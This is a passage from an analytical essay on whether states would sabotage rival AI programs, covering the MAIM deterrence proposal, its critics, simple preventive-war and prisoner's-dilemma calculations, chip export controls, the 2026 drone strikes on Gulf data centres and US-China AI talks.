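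Unreleased models make the leader look weaker than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to its estimate of the American lead, for a total of about nine months. A company may delay a release to test the model's safety, or to conceal its own strength, as an able contestant would.

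An unreleased model can still have visible effects. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partner organisations were already using it to fix them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, after Anthropic had already made the model's abilities public, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release.

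The most important hidden sign is how much of a company's research its own AI systems do. If AI could do all of it, a small lead might grow quickly without the company needing a new building or more staff. Outsiders depend mainly on what the company tells them or what spies find out.

Public tests give only indirect evidence of which AI program will become the strongest. In July 2026 Epoch reported that the best model scored 56 percent on a test of rebuilding computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Most AI research is software work, so the score suggests that the automation of AI research was well under way. In another Epoch test, models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience, which a researcher has to do.

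### Could a rival see enough to act in time?

This question divides supporters and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The critics' arguments below are taken from Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to them. Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Arnold worries that rivals would struggle to observe progress and that a sudden jump could surprise them. Abecassis thinks that once AI systems are improving themselves, the decisive stage could take only days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond.

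Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this stage at months to years, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to learn what it needs. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and other checks that would make programs easier to observe.

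The last point is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy, but anyone who makes it concedes that observation is difficult. Poor visibility would still lead to mistaken attacks. Security may also not stay lax. If companies protect their work better, spies will see less just as the programs become more important.

Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it is much easier to find out what a program is doing than to predict what its results will make possible. If progress in the United States is too fast, for example, China may notice too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Only between these extremes would China have both a reason to act and time to do so. Delaney considers this middle case plausible because progress has been fairly steady so far.

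When an AI program advances steadily, no single step looks like the moment for a rival to act. A country can add chips and train larger models a little at a time. Even automated research can grow gradually, so a rival may struggle to tell when the dangerous stage has begun.

Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This figure is only about what China will believe, and the chance that the United States would really gain such power could be quite different.

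### What probability could a government put on later dominance?

A program becomes dominant only if a decisive lead is possible and the program is ahead at the decisive stage. Forecasts of automated research bear on the first condition, but their estimates of how long the decisive stage would take range from days to years. Automated research would not necessarily bring dominance. Delaney notes that rivals might follow closely behind or steal the leader's models, and that even superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Epoch Brief* describes an argument by Denain and Ho that predictions of rapid transformation often ignore how hard the new technologies would be to build.

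A cautious government might therefore put the chance of a decisive lead within its planning period at 20 percent, and a worried one at 70 percent, though both figures are illustrative assumptions. Each government would then multiply its figure by the chance that a particular target will be in front at the time. Judging by the record since 2023, that chance is about one in three for the company now leading. For American programs as a group, 90 percent seems reasonable because every leader so far has been American, which leaves 10 percent for Chinese programs. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a Chinese company could take a visible lead, but whether one will hold it is still an open question.

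| Possible target | In front when it counts | Becomes dominant, if a decisive lead is 20% likely | Becomes dominant, if a decisive lead is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company now leading | 33% | 7% | 23% |
| All American programs | 90% | 18% | 63% |
| All Chinese programs | 10% | 2% | 7% |

In the earlier illustration, the threshold for an early attack ranged from 14 to 50 percent, depending on how well a late attack would work. No single company gets far above the bottom of that range, and the Chinese programs never reach it. The American programs as a group pass all of the thresholds under the worried forecast, but only the lowest under the cautious one. China's decision would therefore depend much more on what it believes about automated research than on which program is ahead. China would also have to stop several companies at once, which would take far more than the single attack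 in the illustration.

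## Would states sabotage a rising AI program early?

So far, states have slowed rival AI programs mainly by refusing to sell them chips. Nobody has publicly documented a state attack meant to keep an AI program from becoming dominant. The best-known prediction of such attacks is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM mostly predicts an attack once a program makes a visible bid for dominance, when that program would probably already be in the lead.

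### What MAIM predicts

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage such a project, and fear of sabotage should discourage any state from starting one. The attacks would start with mild, covert interference and could escalate to destroying data centers.

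MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but MAIM relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney later separated the two. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and gives each a rough probability:

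- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, though, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and also make the United States back down. All of these figures are personal judgements.

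Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In Amegashie and Runkel's tournament, by contrast, a player who expects to earn nothing in the final will make no effort to change who reaches it. The cases differ because a weak player in the tournament can stop trying and lose nothing, while a state that falls behind in AI may fear for its independence.

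### When an attack would come

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act against "destabilizing" AI projects but do not define the term precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He thinks rivals could detect and disrupt such a project. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would sabotage a project when they saw it as an imminent threat.

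An attack at that stage would still be preventive, because the program would not yet be dominant. But a program capable of fully automated research would almost certainly already be at or near the front, so MAIM mostly describes sabotage of a leader who may soon be out of reach. In the tournament, by contrast, player 1 attacks before anyone has played a match.

Preparations would start much earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies, and that military hackers need little excuse to plan attacks on data centers. They also think states could agree on earlier thresholds if inspections made them enforceable.

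David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an even earlier threshold. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that waiting for automated research leaves almost no margin for error, and suggests acting when a country makes advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in data centers. The table compares the three possible triggers.

| Trigger for sabotage | Suggested by | Advantage | Drawback |
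|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips, or gathering them in large data centers | MIRI | Relatively easy to see, and takes time | Also delays useful AI |
| Breaking agreed limits short of fully automated research | Hendrycks and Khoja | Leaves more time to respond | Needs inspections that a rival may refuse |
| Fully automated AI research | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Looks most like a bid for dominance | May leave little time |

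Only the first trigger clearly allows an attack before anyone appears close to a decisive lead. In a related proposal from 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for countries to agree to stop developing the most advanced AI, and to be willing to destroy a data center used to break the agreement. Such an attack would enforce a rule that applied to everyone, so it would not depend on which program was ahead.

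The leader could also attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers five views of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In one of them, Karl Mueller of RAND, a research organisation, says that a state might attack because a rival seems about to win, or because it has AGI itself and wants to keep its advantage. The second motive is closer to player 1's in the tournament.

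### Would states know when to attack?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI programs advance in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would clearly justify an attack. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that a model that improves at ordinary programming probably also improves at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress from a distance.

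Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a program for crossing a line unless it can see when that happens, which requires inspections. The state could threaten to damage something else, such as harmless AI projects, but he expects states to resist such blackmail.

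Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, see another obstacle. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, without trying to limit AI as a whole.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack must be, yet no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. A rival that misjudged the threshold for sabotage could learn from a mild early attack that it had gone too far.

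It is hard to know how much the power grid example proves, because states may have left the grid alone for other reasons. Attacking a grid is also a single, unusual act, whereas AI companies improve their models all the time for ordinary commercial reasons. The threat would have to make them stop something they are already doing, and a vague threat seems less likely to do that than to deter a grid attack.

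Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the long uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. A state that cannot see how far a rival has progressed may strike early rather than risk facing a stronger opponent later. She therefore thinks faster progress could be safer, provided governments can see test results and how much computing power companies are using. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, mistaken attacks happen when the attacker has seen nothing. But another contributor, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that racing makes companies neglect safety and security. Companies in a close race also have reasons to hide the information that Kreps thinks governments need.

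### Would a sabotaged program recover?

An AI company keeps copies of its work. Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that if the company discovers interference, it can go back to an earlier version and lose only the progress since then. Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere.

Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often covertly sabotage each other's AI programs, and both programs continue, but more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development, though he admits his sample is small.

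Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having a rival destroy it. The threat of sabotage may therefore give a state little reason to stop.

Suppose continuing a program costs 10, finishing it is worth 100, and giving it up is worth nothing. If sabotage works with probability s, the program's expected value is

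100(1 − s) − 10.

The state continues unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If sabotage works 60 percent of the time, continuing is still worth 30, so the rival would have to threaten more than 30 in additional damage. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. MAIM would probably need threats against more than the AI program, which would make MAIM more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the program. A state that fears sabotage may choose less threatening ways of developing AI, or divert money from research to protection. If it ignores repeated warnings and protects the program anyway, its rivals learn more about its intentions.

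In a race, sabotage that only delays a rival can also be enough. Delaying the American programs by six months could remove most of their lead over China's, although Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too. China would have to attack again if the American programs later regained their lead.

### Would sabotage lead to war?

A state considering sabotage may fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. Delaney adds that AI data centers are closely tied to the wider economy and the military, so the United States might see an attack on them as more hostile than China intended.

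Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with limited attacks, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happens. They also expect governments to come to see the pursuit of superintelligence as a threat. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance. They think sabotaging such a bid could be proportionate self-defence.

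This defence of gradual escalation conflicts with another of their claims, that MAIM would work even if the victim did not know who was responsible, because any developer would still fear sabotage. But for a mild attack to work as a warning to stop, the rival must recognise it as an attack and know what the attacker wants. A covert attack carries less risk of retaliation but is a worse warning, because the victim might think the damage was accidental or blame the wrong country.

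How large a threat would justify sabotage depends on the chance that sabotage leads to war. Powell's condition for preventive war gives the threshold, provided the expected losses from an attack include those from a war it might start. Suppose sabotage destroys 2 percent of what is at stake and a resulting war would destroy another 60 percent. The table shows roughly how the threshold changes with the chance of war.

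| Chance that sabotage leads to war | Expected share destroyed | Increase in the rival's chance of winning that justifies an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | More than 2 points |
| 10% | 8% | More than 9 points |
| 30% | 20% | More than 25 points |
| 50% | 32% | More than 47 points |

The real increase would have to be larger if sabotage only delayed the rival. Even so, an attacker confident of avoiding war could act against a modest threat, while one that saw an even chance of war would need to expect something close to a takeover. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller makes the related point that even a small chance of success may justify an attack if the attacker would lose very little by trying.

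### Would superintelligence make a state dominant?

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would have this effect. In his contribution to the book by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Such an attack would be extremely complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect important systems from outside networks. He also argues that AGI would not provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack, and that new weapons would take time to build even if AI designed them quickly.

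Fearon concludes that states have less reason to take extreme action to stop another state from getting AGI first. This is consistent with his earlier work on preventive war. If nuclear weapons limit what a rising state can demand, a state that falls behind in AI has less to fear from waiting.

Wildeford and Delaney are doubtful too, partly because a rival may be able to steal the leader's AI models. A reader replying under their article suggests that such theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. In the contest models, theft would be closer to effort, since the leader can still use the stolen AI model.

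Hendrycks and Khoja, however, argue that fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot base their security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong. This possibility gives states a good reason to spy on AI programs and prepare for the worst, but it does not show that an attack would be worth its risks.

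Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless, or fail to attack when the danger was real. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Mueller notes that preventive attacks would interfere with this strategy.

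### What formal models leave out

RAND describes a study in which the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each choose how fast to develop their own programs, and each may push ahead rather than hold back for fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage. There seems to be no published formal model in which a state can sabotage a foreign AI program before any program has taken the lead.

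To see how sabotage could change the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose a state that holds back can pay 1 to sabotage one that races. If the sabotage works, the saboteur gets 3 before its costs and the racer gets −1. If it fails, the payoffs are still 0 and 5. With a 60 percent chance of success:

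- racing while the other state holds back is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 3 for holding back;
- sabotaging a racer is worth 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

The threat of sabotage is credible, and neither state wants to race alone. If sabotage worked less than a third of the time, a state would lose more than it gained by attempting it, and both states would race.

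In the earlier example, a 60 percent chance of sabotage did not stop the program, because the state got nothing for giving it up. Here, a state that holds back gets its rival's restraint in return. Delaney similarly expects the United States to be more willing to slow down if China does too. Sabotage makes mutual restraint possible in this example but does not guarantee it. Both states racing is still an equilibrium, because a state that held back alone and relied on sabotage would get 0.8 instead of 1.

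The example leaves out most of what determines the timing of an attack. In a real AI race, each country has several companies, nobody is sure which is strongest, and followers learn from leaders. The contest and preventive-war models include some of these features, but none includes them all.

### Do the conditions for an early attack hold?

In the models, waiting hurts a contestant if the leader can get out of reach. No AI company seems close to doing so now, given how often the lead changes hands. Fully automated research could change this, but a state that expects to see it coming has a reason to wait, because most programs it could attack today would never become dominant. A state that expects the decisive stage to last only days has a stronger reason to act before it begins.

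An early attack also has to do lasting damage. Interfering with one model might set a company back days or weeks, while replacing a data center would take much longer. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The most lasting damage may therefore come from attacking the earliest stage of production, when it is hardest to know which AI program will lead.

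If a state attacked a single company, other companies would share much of the benefit. Suppose three American companies each have a 30 percent chance of being in front at the decisive stage, and Chinese companies together have 10 percent. If China removes one American company and the remaining companies divide its chance in proportion to their own, China's chance rises only to 14 percent. If China instead halves the strength of all three, its chance rises to 18 percent. Russia and other states could also benefit from either attack without taking part, if they feared American dominance more than Chinese dominance.

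AI programs may become harder to attack as they grow, because their owners can protect data centers, spread work over more sites and improve cybersecurity. But a larger program also has more buildings and staff, so it may be easier to find and spy on.

Some critics of MAIM want to make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the network of companies and facilities behind American AI more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a heavily protected race would cause panic and escalation.

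Resilience can discourage early sabotage or encourage it. Resilience that is already in place makes an attack at any stage less likely to work, but if it will take years to build, a rival may want to attack before it is finished. In the illustration of whether to attack or wait, a less effective late attack similarly lowered the threshold for an early one.

These conditions favour restricting chips over attacking one company's data center. Chip restrictions affect a whole country's programs, their effects last longer, and they are much less likely to start a war.

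### Are export controls a form of sabotage?

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and no Chinese company was leading in AI. A month earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department said the controls were meant to keep the technology from supporting China's military and its human rights abuses.

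Whether export controls count as sabotage depends on the definition. Mueller limits preventive attacks to armed force and related methods such as cyberattacks, and excludes "tools of normal peaceful competition", which seems to rule out export controls. Delaney also separates them from sabotage, grouping them with sanctions and other pressure not directly related to AI, but that description does not fit controls on AI chips very well. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis asks why states are not already using threats or sabotage "beyond export controls" to stop AI progress, which suggests he sees the controls as a mild version of the same thing.

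In the economics of contests, by contrast, even lawful conduct counts as sabotage if its purpose is to weaken a rival. By that standard, a country that gives up chip sales to keep a rival's AI programs weak is committing sabotage. If it only wants to keep the chips away from the rival's military, the slower progress of commercial AI is a side effect. Sullivan's remark supports the first motive and the official justification supports the second, though both could be present.

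US export controls on AI chips are the best available example of a state weakening future AI rivals before they have a lead. They also show how the costs can change a government's mind. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the chips previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips, so they may do less damage over time.

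China has used similar pressure. In October 2025, it announced wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed in chipmaking and many other high-tech industries. It suspended them the following month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. The controls were part of a broader trade dispute, so they are weak evidence that China was trying to slow American AI.

### Attacks and talks so far

At least one state has attacked data centers. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. An Iranian news agency said Iran had wanted to find out what role such centers played in enemy military and intelligence activities. The stated motive was therefore about the current war, not future dominance in AI. The data centers also provided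 general computing services and were not known for training the most advanced models.

These strikes show that a state at war may treat data centers as military targets, but not that a state would start a conflict to stop an AI program. No attack of that kind has been documented, but this is only limited evidence that none has happened, because victims may not notice covert sabotage or may keep it secret.

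The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November.

A channel for discussing incidents could help prevent mistaken retaliation for suspected sabotage. If a data center failed during a crisis, one government could ask the other about it first. But talking does not solve the commitment problem, because a promise not to use superintelligence for dominance is no more credible when made through an official channel. A rival would still need some way to check what the AI program was doing.
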